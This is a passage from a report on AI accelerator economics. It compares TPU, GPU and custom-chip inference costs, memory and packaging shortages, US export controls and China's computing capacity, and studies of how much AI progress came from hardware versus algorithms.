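At 20 tokens per second per user, each TPU processed 9,364 tokens per second, about 5% more than Nvidia's B200 or B300. It processed 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200 and 96% more than the B300, and almost all of that advantage comes from its lower hourly cost. SemiAnalysis puts Google's cost at $1.03 per chip-hour, and its ratios imply about $1.21 for an outside buyer of a TPU, compared with $1.73 for a B200 and $2.26 for a B300. These are estimates of the cost of owning the hardware, not market prices.

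At 100 tokens per second per user, a million tokens cost $0.181 on the TPU and $0.222 on the B200. The TPU was about 14% slower but 19% cheaper at those hourly costs. In the high-throughput test, users waited 5.4 seconds for an answer to begin on the TPU, 3.8 on the B200 and 2.4 on the B300.

Google's engineers and Inferact, which works on the vLLM serving program, spent hundreds of hours tuning the TPU software but had not finished the part that runs prefill and decode on separate chips. Nvidia's GB300 racks, which ran the two stages separately, produced about 30% more tokens per dollar than the TPUs at medium response times. Nvidia's chips also remained ahead in 4-bit arithmetic, which the TPU v7 does not support directly.

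Two months later, *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reported AgentX results for four models. On Qwen3.5, with prefill and decode now on separate TPUs, the TPU v7 in 8 bits beat the GB300 in 8 bits at every speed and matched it in 4 bits. On GLM-5.2, the TPU processed 1.2 to 2.7 times as many tokens per dollar as the B200, the B300 and AMD's MI355X in 8 bits, though Nvidia's chips beat it in 4 bits, with some loss of accuracy. On Muse Spark Open, whose architecture Meta had designed with GPUs in mind, the TPU was still competitive on cost.

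Nvidia responded by assigning engineers and AI agents to improve its Qwen3.5 result. Its first new entry still cost 1.64 times as much per token as the TPU at most response speeds. Shan and colleagues think further tuning could give Nvidia a slight lead at 4-bit precision. So the ranking on this model depends partly on how much work each company has recently put into it.

GPUs also differ from one another by about as much as they differ from the TPU. On SemiAnalysis' October dashboard, *Agentic Inference Costs*, AMD's MI355X was 39% cheaper than the B200 for Kimi K3 but 48% more expensive for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The B300 was 68% cheaper than the older B200 for Qwen3.5 but 40% more expensive for Kimi K3. These chips ran different serving programs, and some used different number formats, so the dashboard compares whole set-ups rather than hardware alone. Given that variation, a TPU advantage of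 19% on one model is too small to support a general ranking.

In November 2026, InferenceX did not yet include SambaNova or Trainium, the largest custom-chip programme after Google's. It does not list Cerebras either.

### What chip makers report

In August 2026, OpenAI published the first figures for Jalapeño, the inference chip it designed with Broadcom. TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* reports that, on three open models, the chip delivered 1.5 to 1.9 times as much throughput per kilowatt as Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks and cut response times by a factor of 1.7 to 3.6.

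Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Jalapeño* that OpenAI's chip beat every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip they had been able to test. OpenAI supplied the numbers for Jalapeño. SemiAnalysis watched the InferenceX runs in OpenAI's laboratory but did not run the full suite and had seen no AgentX results. Jalapeño generated one token per pass, and its largest efficiency lead fell to about 1.5× when OpenAI compared it with a GB300 that used speculative decoding.

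Measured per chip instead of per kilowatt, the GB300 produced 20% to 25% more. The specifications in Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) article on Jalapeño help explain the result.

| | Jalapeño | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 4-bit speed (trillion operations/s) | 13,400 | 15,000 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 15.4 | 8 |
| Rated power (watts) | 700 | 1,400 |

Jalapeño has almost twice the bandwidth of the GB300 but produced less in total. The prompts were eight times as long as the answers, so much of the work was prefill, where arithmetic matters more than bandwidth. The extra bandwidth probably contributed to the shorter response times. It comes from HBM4, a newer generation of memory than the GB300's, and Nvidia's Rubin also uses HBM4. OpenAI did not publish a comparison with Rubin, so nobody can yet tell how much of Jalapeño's lead comes from its specialised design and how much from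 newer memory.

Nvidia also has a specialised accelerator, the Groq 3 LPX rack, whose 256 chips store the weights in SRAM. It replaced the Rubin CPX prefill chip in Nvidia's plans, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) article on the rack. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measured the rack at 3,431 tokens per second on Gemma 4 31B with 100,000 tokens of context, compared with 870 for the fastest public service. However, the rack answered one request at a time on a private service, while its competitors were serving many customers at once. The whole rack holds 128 GB, less than half the 288 GB on one Rubin GPU, so very large models would need several racks.

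Two other claims come with even less detail, and neither includes a test that an outsider could repeat. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said Google's TPU v8i, which began shipping in 2026, is comparable to Vera Rubin or better. ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое* reports that Thomas Kurian, who runs Google's cloud business, told investors that its prices were 2.7 times better for training and 80% better for inference.

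### Who uses custom chips

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Nvidia's chips provided over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, with Google and Amazon supplying much of the rest. In its quarterly data, a designer's share depends heavily on what is counted. The table adds up Epoch's estimates for the third quarter of 2024.

| Designer | Chips shipped | H100-equivalents | Share of chips | Share of computing capacity |
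|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1,066,000 | 832,000 | 47% | 61% |
| Google | 559,000 | 183,000 | 25% | 13% |
| Amazon | 375,000 | 132,000 | 17% | 10% |
| AMD | 142,000 | 169,000 | 6% | 12% |
| Huawei | 113,000 | 45,000 | 5% | 3% |

Google and Amazon shipped 41% of the chips but 23% of the capacity, because most of their chips were smaller. Epoch AI calls some of its Amazon figures speculative. H100-equivalents are based only on peak 8-bit speed, so Epoch considers them most accurate for training, which is usually limited by compute.

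In *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter. Their combined capacity doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents as newer chips replaced older ones, and was about 11 times Google's total for the same quarter of 2024. If the capacity sold each quarter by all designers grew 2.5× a year over those two years, as Epoch estimates, Google's share of new capacity rose from 13% to roughly 24%.

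Every generation of Google's Gemini models has run on TPUs. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Nvidia GPUs, according to *Anthropic's $21B Broadcom Order Signals TPU Momentum vs Nvidia* (2025). Ibarra and colleagues report that Anthropic has committed to more than a million TPUs and uses them mainly for training. It buys about 400,000 and rents the rest. Shan and colleagues also list Meta, Oracle and OpenAI as TPU customers.

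OpenAI's Jalapeño chip is not for training, so the company still depends heavily on Nvidia and also buys from AMD and Cerebras, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). OpenAI expects to install a limited number of Jalapeño systems in 2026 and more in 2027. Anthropic confirmed in August 2026 that it also wants to build its own chip.

The plans for the next two years are far larger. Broadcom told investors that Anthropic intends to install 5 gigawatts of TPU v8i chips in 2027 and another 10 in 2028, and that OpenAI could install more than 5 gigawatts of its next Jalapeño chip in 2028, according to Asianet Newsable's *Broadcom Sees $230B In AI Revenue By 2028*. Broadcom expects its AI chip revenue to double in both years, reaching $230 billion in 2028. These are a supplier's forecasts, and they depend on the customers being able to pay. Broadcom has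 brought in the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to help finance more than 20 gigawatts for the two companies.

Amazon, Microsoft and Meta also design chips. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) cites a projection that servers with custom chips would make up 27.8% of AI server shipments in 2026, and that custom-chip shipments would grow 44.6%, compared with 16.1% for GPUs. But Meta and Microsoft produce far fewer custom chips than Google and Amazon, according to Epoch.

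### Are custom chips necessary?

Developers can train strong models without custom chips. OpenAI has relied on GPUs, and DeepSeek trained V3 on GPUs with deliberately slowed links. Google and Anthropic train leading models largely on custom chips, but the four companies differ in too many other ways for their results to show which hardware is better. The GPUs also contain matrix units of their own, so these examples do not show that developers could do without specialised arithmetic.

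The case for specialised accelerators is stronger when a single user needs very fast answers. Nvidia rates a Rubin GPU's memory bandwidth at about 22 TB/s, enough to read Gemma 4 31B's 8-bit weights, which take up 31 GB, about 710 times a second. To reach the Groq rack's 3,431 tokens per second, a GPU would have to produce almost five tokens per pass, or several GPUs would have to share the model, which adds communication delays. Chips that keep weights in SRAM may well be the only practical way to sell that speed. Most users do not need it, and customers who do can stay with Nvidia, which now sells such a chip itself.

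The evidence suggests that specialised accelerators cost less than GPUs for ordinary serving, though with a wide margin of error. Compared with a B200, the TPU had a 19% lower cost at one speed and delivered 50% more tokens per dollar at another. Software changes can make a bigger difference, since an H100 ran up to 2.14 times slower with recent improvements switched off. An operator that has not yet tuned its GPU software may therefore gain more from tuning it than from changing chips.

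It is also unclear how much of the lower cost comes from specialisation. Dividing each chip's estimated cost in Epoch's database by its number of H100-equivalents gives a cost per H100-equivalent.

| Chip | Type | Estimated cost | Cost per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | GPU | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| AMD MI300X | GPU | $12,500 | $9,500 |
| Google TPU v5p | Custom | $6,000 | $13,000 |
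| Amazon Trainium2 | Custom | $4,000 | $5,900 |
| Google TPU v6e | Custom | $4,100 | $4,400 |

The MI300X is a GPU, yet it costs less per unit of peak speed than the TPU v5p, and less than half as much as the H100. Nvidia's price therefore accounts for much of the gap between the H100 and the TPU. The TPU figures probably reflect what Google pays Broadcom and leave out the cost of Google's own designers, while the H100 figure includes Nvidia's profit. The comparison also leaves out memory bandwidth and software, and software is one reason customers still pay more for Nvidia's chips.

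A company that designs its own chip avoids paying Nvidia's profit margin but must pay for design and software, and only a very large buyer can spread that cost over enough chips. SemiAnalysis considers first-generation chips generally uncompetitive, with Jalapeño an exception. Small laboratories can rent TPUs, but Google's engineers needed hundreds of hours to tune one model for them.

Custom chips also give buyers bargaining power. SemiAnalysis argued in November 2025 that TPUs bring gains "even before turning one on", presumably because Nvidia has to offer better terms to a customer who could leave. OpenAI's reasons for building Jalapeño include relying less on a single supplier and lowering running costs, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Jalapeno Chip Is Outperforming Nvidia, AMD And Google Chips, SemiAnalysis Says*. A company that wants to depend less on its supplier might build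 a chip no better than a GPU, so the fact that it is building one is weak evidence that the chip is technically better.

Anthropic and OpenAI both use a mix of GPUs and custom chips, which is consistent with this view, since a company that found custom chips indispensable would have less reason to keep buying GPUs. A shortage alone could also explain the mix, because buyers would take any chip they could get. Custom chips only partly protect against a shortage, because Google's and Amazon's rely on the same advanced manufacturing, HBM and packaging as Nvidia's.

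## What shortages and export controls show

A shortage of HBM, packaging or advanced manufacturing limits how many accelerators, including custom chips, companies can build. Prices, order books and estimates of who buys each component can show which of the three is scarcest.

### Packaging ran short first, then memory

An AI chip combines one or more logic dies, which do the arithmetic, with several HBM stacks on a thin layer of silicon wiring. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced logic dies and also assembles the package, in a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the HBM.

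According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the main bottleneck from late 2024 to early 2025, when Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. TSMC nearly doubled its CoWoS capacity over the next year, and HBM became the bottleneck as the four companies moved to chips with more memory. Nvidia's B300, for example, has 288 GB of HBM, compared with 141 GB on the H200. In the second half of 2025 the four companies bought almost all the HBM available, even though new US export rules had removed Chinese buyers from the market.

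Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and over 90% of its HBM by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers. It infers chip sales mainly from company accounts, converts them into components using each chip's die size, memory capacity and manufacturing losses, and adds the parts that Nvidia and AMD hold in stock. It then compares this demand with supply, using Micron's figures for the size of the HBM market ($18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025) and analysts' estimates of TSMC's packaging capacity.

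The 90% figure is weaker evidence of a shortage than it looks, because manufacturers make HBM and CoWoS packages almost exclusively for AI chips, and AI companies would buy nearly all of them even in a glut. The behaviour of buyers and sellers is better evidence. All three HBM makers have effectively sold out, and customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and the lithography machines to equip them. Customers would have little reason to finance memory production if they expected a shortage of some other part to limit their chip supply.

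Makers of phones, PCs and networking chips use most of the other 88% of logic capacity, so AI companies could get more wafers by outbidding them, without waiting for a new factory. Epoch expects this slack to shrink as chips such as Nvidia's Rubin move to TSMC's 3-nanometre process and AI takes a larger share of its capacity.

### HBM's share of the cost

Epoch AI also estimated what the four designers spend on each component by multiplying its cost per chip by the number of chips produced. The ranges below show a component's share of spending if its cost is at one end of Epoch's 90% interval and every other component's cost is at the opposite end.

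| Component | Share, early 2024 | Range | Share, late 2025 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 52% | 42–62% | 63% | 54–73% |
| Packaging | 19% | 12–27% | 15% | 9–22% |
| Logic dies | 14% | 10–20% | 13% | 9–19% |
| Other parts | 15% | 11–21% | 10% | 7–12% |

The two ranges for HBM overlap, but an error in the assumed HBM price would probably shift both estimates in the same direction, so the increase is more certain than either estimate.

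Spending on components rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. If HBM made up a little over half of the 2024 total, spending on it grew 2.7×, from about $12 billion to $32 billion. Ma and Patterson report that the price per gigabyte rose 1.35× between 2023 and 2025, so the designers must have bought roughly twice as much HBM.

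HBM can make up a large share of a chip's cost without limiting how many chips anyone can build, provided that HBM makers can fill any order at the going price. A rising price does not prove a shortage either, because stacking more dies is difficult, which would raise HBM's price even if there were plenty of factories. DDR4, an ordinary kind of memory, became cheaper over roughly the same years, which suggests that there was no general shortage of memory.

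### The shortage of 2026

By 2026 all kinds of memory and storage were in short supply, and their prices surged. HBM is a type of DRAM, so its makers can produce more of it by making less ordinary memory. According to Micron, as reported by the newsletter kenhuangus, a bit of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a bit of DDR5. *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites a projection that data centres will take about 70% of the world's memory output in 2026.

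The memory shortage affects buyers outside AI. CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* reports that Dell expected to raise its PC prices by 15% to 20%, and that DRAM accounts for up to 30% of the input costs of phones and laptops. Large AI companies can afford the higher prices and have signed multi-year contracts. Universities and smaller companies have less to spend, so the shortage also affects who gets computing power.

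Most forecasts put relief in 2028 or later:

- Intel's chief executive said in early 2026 that there would be no relief until 2028.
- SK Hynix's new factories are unlikely to ease the shortage before late 2027, and Micron's two in Idaho will not open until at least 2027. SK Hynix's chief executive expects demand to exceed supply in 2030 even with new factories.
- The market research firm IDC (2026) expects the imbalance to last beyond 2027 in key segments.
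- Hwang (2026), in *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 27*, names 2028 as the likely turning point, while noting that some analysts predict a shortage until 2030.

Memory suppliers benefit from forecasts of a long shortage, which encourage customers to sign long contracts at high prices. IDC says producers are also prolonging the shortage by putting profit ahead of volume. But new supply would be slow to arrive anyway, because a memory factory costs $15 billion to $20 billion and usually takes several years to start production. Memory makers have overbuilt in the past, and *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) raises the risk of overcapacity after the current shortage.

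### Why a shortage is not the memory wall

New factories can end a shortage but cannot remove the memory wall. If manufacturers doubled their output of today's HBM stacks, companies could build up to twice as many chips, provided HBM is what limits production. Each chip would be no faster, so a single user of the 70-billion-weight model on an H100 would still get at most 48 tokens per second. If instead each stack became twice as fast and output stayed the same, that limit would rise to 96 tokens per second, but companies could not build more chips.

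Chip designers respond to the memory wall in ways that make the HBM shortage worse. One B300 contains enough HBM for two H200s, but it reads 8 TB/s, while the two H200s together would read 9.6 TB/s. Nvidia's newer chip therefore gets less bandwidth from each gigabyte. It can still be the better use of scarce memory, because the closely related GB300 is worth about four H200s for agentic work, even on a cautious reading of Epoch's Inference Performance Index.

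Software affects both limits. Methods that shrink the KV cache let a chip serve more users with the same HBM, which raises output without more HBM production. They may not reduce orders for HBM, because demand for tokens is growing so quickly. In Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimate that the world's capacity to serve tokens is growing 3× to 4× a year and that demand is growing about 10×. Epoch calls the analysis informal, and demand is difficult to measure. But if both rates are right, the ratio of demand to supply grows about threefold every year, and the shortage will extend well beyond HBM.

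### Electric power as a rival limit

An accelerator also needs a building with electricity and cooling. A company that lacks the power connection to run the chips it already has would gain nothing from more HBM. Whether power or HBM is scarcer depends on the place.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, illustrates the second case. Epoch AI published a study of it in November 2026, and the Spanish technology site Xataka describes the method in *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. Epoch counted and measured the cooling equipment in satellite images, calculated how much heat it could remove, and inferred how much electricity the computers use. It estimated the number and type of chips from Huawei's sales, allowing for the delay between sale and installation. It then checked its power estimate against the site's substation (304 MW) and backup generators (230 MW).

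Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with computing equipment drawing 170 MW, or about 2,100 watts per H100-equivalent. Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much work per watt, so the same power could run about 200,000 H100-equivalents. Xataka concludes that chips limit data centres in China, while electricity limits them in the West.

Inefficient chips still cost more to run. According to Trivium China's *Doing their own work well*, Chinese technology companies complained that domestic chips raised their electricity bills, and local governments responded with subsidies that cut the bills of some large data centres by up to half. Subsidies can offset the cost of electricity, but they would do little for an American operator who cannot get a grid connection.

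Where power is the limit, the best chip is the one that does the most work per watt, so the energy savings of HBM and specialised decode chips matter more.

### Export controls as a natural experiment

The US government has restricted the chips that Chinese laboratories can buy, which is close to an experiment on whether more hardware speeds up AI progress. Comparing these laboratories with American ones gives some evidence of how much hardware matters.

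The restrictions have changed often. Before October 2022, Chinese companies could legally buy Nvidia's A100. Nvidia later sold them modified chips, including the H800, which has slower links between chips, and the H20, whose high memory bandwidth relative to its arithmetic speed makes it much better at decode than its peak speed suggests. A limit on arithmetic speed alone would not account for this advantage, and US licensing rules have since considered memory bandwidth as well. The change is evidence that officials think memory bandwidth matters, but not of how much it matters.

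In 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20. Nvidia sold none in China in the second quarter of its 2026 financial year, and its total H20 sales fell by $4 billion, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. In January 2026 Washington partly reversed its policy and began to consider licences for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, exporters must show that the sales do not disadvantage American buyers, Chinese customers must adopt procedures for complying with the rules, and the chips must be available for independent testing in the United States. The first condition links the export rules to the component shortage, because two exported H200s use about as much HBM as one B300 for an American customer.

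The Institute for Progress, a Washington research group, points out that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters used mostly chips of the H200's generation in December 2025. Large H200 sales to China would therefore make export controls a much weaker test of whether compute limits deep learning. But in September 2026, ITPro's *Huawei is positioning itself as a viable alternative* (2026) still reported no new supply of advanced Nvidia or AMD chips into China.

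Some of the gap in hardware is the result of Chinese policy. In November 2025 Beijing ordered state-funded data centres to stop buying and using foreign AI chips, according to *Signaling Confidence in Its Domestic Industry, China Bans Foreign AI Chips* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank.

### How much computing power China has

Estimates of China's share of AI computing power differ mainly in what they count. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and domestic production to estimate that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese organisations can use roughly 2.5 million H100-equivalents, including what they rent from foreign cloud companies. That is about an eighth of the 20 million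 made by the leading designers.

The Institute for Progress, in a study reported by ServerNews, gives a higher and more recent figure for China of 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, about 1 million of them in foreign clouds. It expects the total to reach 8.8 million in 2027, with 2.8 million in foreign clouds and American-designed chips providing about 65% of the total. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat their own figures for China as lower bounds because they count only verified systems and information about China's infrastructure is scarce.

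China's domestic chips add little computing power so far. Epoch estimates that the chips Huawei produces in 2026 will have less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations made a similar estimate with deliberately generous assumptions about Huawei's output, and expects the share to fall to 2% in 2027.

Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei shows both kinds of limit described above. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei, which is limited mainly by not having enough memory to finish its chips. By 2028, Epoch expects Chinese factories to narrow that gap to 11 times, while Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from almost 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the 2028 figures gives a gap in total computing power of about 100 times, which matches Epoch's estimate that Huawei's share could fall to around 1%. More HBM would still help,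 but the performance of each chip would increasingly be the limit. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

The Horinger site has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This comparison helps show how large a training run each country can do at one site, but it is a poor guide to national totals. Epoch expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, but Colossus 2 will also have grown by then. These figures all measure peak arithmetic, so they do not show whether China's gap in memory bandwidth is larger or smaller.

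### How far behind Chinese models are

The gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller than the gap in hardware. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Chinese models lag by about 6.5 months, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. It also cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found a gap of only 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models in March 2026 on Arena, which ranks models by which answers people prefer. The gap may be larger on harder tasks. American and British government testers found Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, significantly weaker than the latest American models in cyber capabilities.

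Epoch found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been about four months behind the best closed ones. This gap does not measure China's lag, because some American companies also publish their weights and some Chinese companies keep theirs closed.

The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China. According to Heffernan, the institute's analysis found that this advantage would produce a lead of about 13 months, but that Chinese laboratories recover about half of that through distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of training compute would add about three months to the lead before distillation.

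That lead is short compared with the gap in hardware. The computing power used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1× a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), so a 16-fold gap would take about two years to close. A laboratory two years behind in computing power would be about 13 months behind in capability without distillation, and 6.5 months behind with it. This calculation is rough because it applies a growth rate for individual models to a gap between countries, but it suggests that computing power matters a good deal and is not the only source of progress.

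### What else differs between the two countries

American and Chinese laboratories differ in more than their hardware, so comparing them is not a proper experiment. Some of the other differences make the effect of the export controls look larger than it was, while four make it look smaller because they gave Chinese laboratories more computing power than the rules allowed or intended.

- Smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, by Epoch's estimate. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's computing power. Trade records also point to smuggling. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.
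- Chinese companies rent restricted chips abroad, which US rules generally permit as long as the customer and the use are not on a restricted list. Epoch AI leaves this rented capacity out of its smuggling estimate.
- Companies stocked up before the rules took effect. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone. At eight stacks per chip, as on Nvidia's B200, that is enough for about 875,000 chips. SemiAnalysis (2025) reports that Huawei also holds more than 2.9 million logic dies made by TSMC.
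- Distillation lets a laboratory benefit from computing power it does not own. China has rejected American accusations that its developers do this aggressively, and its embassy called similar claims about Moonshot, the company that makes Kimi, entirely unfounded. If the American estimate is right, the lag in models understates what hardware is worth, since the Chinese models depend partly on training runs done on American chips.

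Other differences between the countries, the largest of which is spending, make the controls look more powerful than they are. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that American cloud companies will spend about $764 billion on infrastructure in 2026, compared with $102 billion for China's major companies. If spending translated directly into computing power, this 7.5-fold gap would account for almost three of the four doublings between the countries. But Chinese companies may spend less partly because the controls stop them from buying the chips they want.

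Kyle Chan, in testimony to the US House committee on competition with China, names both export controls and limited capital as constraints on Chinese laboratories, especially start-ups. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, says that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described limited access to advanced chips as their major constraint. These companies know their own position better than outsiders do, but they also have a reason to blame foreign rules for falling behind.

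Chinese chips also differ from Western ones in their software, which Epoch AI describes as bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training when they can get them. A laboratory that moves to Huawei chips loses engineering time as well as computing power. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that DeepSeek nevertheless optimised V4 for Huawei's chips, and that the resulting demand raised the price of Huawei's Ascend 950PR by about 20%.

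The controls provide even less evidence about memory in particular, because Chinese laboratories lost arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth and fast links at the same time. The H800 and H20 chips come closest to separating these effects. DeepSeek trained a strong model on H800s by redesigning its program to work around their slow links, so that restriction alone did not keep the company far from the frontier. A test for memory would compare two similar laboratories with the same arithmetic speed but different memory bandwidth, and the export rules never created such a pair.

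## What studies of past AI progress attribute to hardware

Besides comparing countries to judge the value of hardware, researchers have tried to work out how much of the improvement in AI systems over the past decade or more came from computation.

### GPUs and the 2012 ImageNet result

From 2010, researchers competed each year to classify photographs from a database called ImageNet. AlexNet, a deep neural network, won in 2012, and deep learning soon beat older methods in translation and speech recognition too.

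The main ideas behind deep learning were decades old before computers were fast enough to show their worth. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) traces backpropagation, the standard way of working out how each weight should change, to 1963, and its use in AlexNet's type of image network to 1989. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPUs at first ran neural networks 5 to 15 times as fast as ordinary processors, and more than 35 times as fast by 2012. Google used 16,000 processor cores that year to train a network that recognised cats. Another team did the same task a year later with two processor cores and four GPUs.

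Hooker attributes much of the delay to memory. An ordinary processor exchanges data with its memory through a single channel, so training a network of many layers quickly exhausted the bandwidth. But she credits the GPU's success to parallel arithmetic, which gave it more FLOP/s. The 35-fold gain is for the whole chip, so it can't be used to separate the contribution of memory bandwidth from that of parallel arithmetic.

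Faster chips explain only a small part of the growth in training computation after AlexNet. AlexNet was trained on two GPUs for five or six days. In 2019, the image classifier NoisyStudent was trained on about 1,000 TPUs for six days, or roughly 550 times as many chip-days. Thompson and colleagues report that the computation used to train leading systems grew about tenfold a year between 2012 and 2019, mostly because laboratories ran more machines for longer.

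### Ideas that suit the chips

Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. For decades, neural networks lost this lottery to programs that reasoned with explicit logical rules and ran well on ordinary processors.

Hooker argues that specialised chips make the problem worse. Developing a chip typically takes two to three years and costs $30 million to $80 million, and it pays off only if people still want to run the same kind of program more than three years later. Designers therefore optimise for models that are already commercially successful. She gives the example of capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects, which run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs.

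*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to language models and suggests that chips optimised for transformers could hold back text diffusion, a different way of generating text. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can also shape hardware by writing software for chips that are not yet common, which creates a market for them. DeepSeek has tried to shape hardware by making requests to chip makers, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips already meet some of those requests.

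Nobody knows whether capsule networks would have succeeded on chips that suited them, and Hooker acknowledges that such counterfactuals are hard to model. Her essay is good evidence that hardware influences which ideas researchers pursue, but it does not measure how much progress the field lost. It also makes it harder to divide credit for progress between hardware and algorithms. If the transformer succeeded partly because it suits GPUs, that part of its success depended on both.

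### A forecast from 2020

Thompson and colleagues collected 1,058 papers to estimate how much computation it took to reduce errors in tasks such as image classification and translation. On ImageNet, they found that computation grows with about the ninth power of performance, so halving the error rate would take about 500 (2⁹) times as much computation. The 95% interval for the power runs from 7 to 13.9, so the factor could be anywhere from 128 to about 15,000.

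They also give a theoretical reason to expect computation to grow steeply. The computation needed for training is proportional to the number of weights times the number of examples. If a network needs more weights than examples, the number of weights must grow with the number of examples. The error falls at best in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes at least four times the examples and four times the weights, or 16 times the computation. Measured computation grew much faster than this minimum, which they took as a sign that better methods were possible.

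Computation explained 43% of the variation in performance between the ImageNet models. A time trend, used as a proxy for better algorithms, explained another 12%. It implied that three years of algorithmic improvement raised performance as much as a tenfold increase in computation.

Thompson and colleagues extended the trend and estimated that cutting the ImageNet error rate from 11.5% to 5% would take 100,000 times as much computation and cost about $100 billion on the hardware of the time. Reaching 1% would cost 10²⁰ dollars. They did not expect anyone to pay this, and concluded that progress would soon stall unless researchers found much more efficient methods.

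The money did not run out as soon as forecast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the computation used to train notable models has grown 4× to 5× a year since 2010. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, so $100 billion is now about five weeks of spending. Companies have spent much of it on language models and little on the benchmarks in the forecast.

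The forecast also depended heavily on holding costs and algorithms fixed. Epoch AI estimates that chips deliver about 30% more computation per dollar each year, which would cut the $100 billion bill almost fivefold over six years. Thompson and colleagues' time trend for algorithms would cut it another hundredfold, to about $200 million, but they doubted that the trend would hold for the best models and suspected that better algorithms might need more computation.

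### Scaling laws and diminishing returns

Thompson and colleagues compared models that differed in many ways. Other researchers trained families of similar models at different sizes, which gave a cleaner relationship called a scaling law. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, and is often called the Chinchilla law after the model they trained:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

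L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of weights, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experiments.

If a laboratory increases only N, the second term shrinks towards zero while the third stays the same, so it should increase both N and the amount of data. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) had proposed an earlier scaling law and recommended putting less of the extra computation into data. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) calculate that switching to the new recipe saved about half to three-quarters of the computation at the scale of leading models.

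Even with the best balance, computation has diminishing returns, because the avoidable part of the loss is proportional to computation raised to a small negative power. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured an exponent of −0.093 and cite −0.154 from Hoffmann and colleagues, who used different data. At these rates, ten times the computation removes 19% to 30% of the avoidable loss, and halving that loss takes between 90 and 1,700 times the computation.

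A lower loss is useful only if it makes the model more capable. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from Epoch's data that doubling training computation adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and multiplying it by ten adds about 15, whatever the starting amount. A laboratory moving from 1,000 chips to 2,000 would gain as much as one moving from 100,000 to 200,000, although the second move costs 100 times as much.

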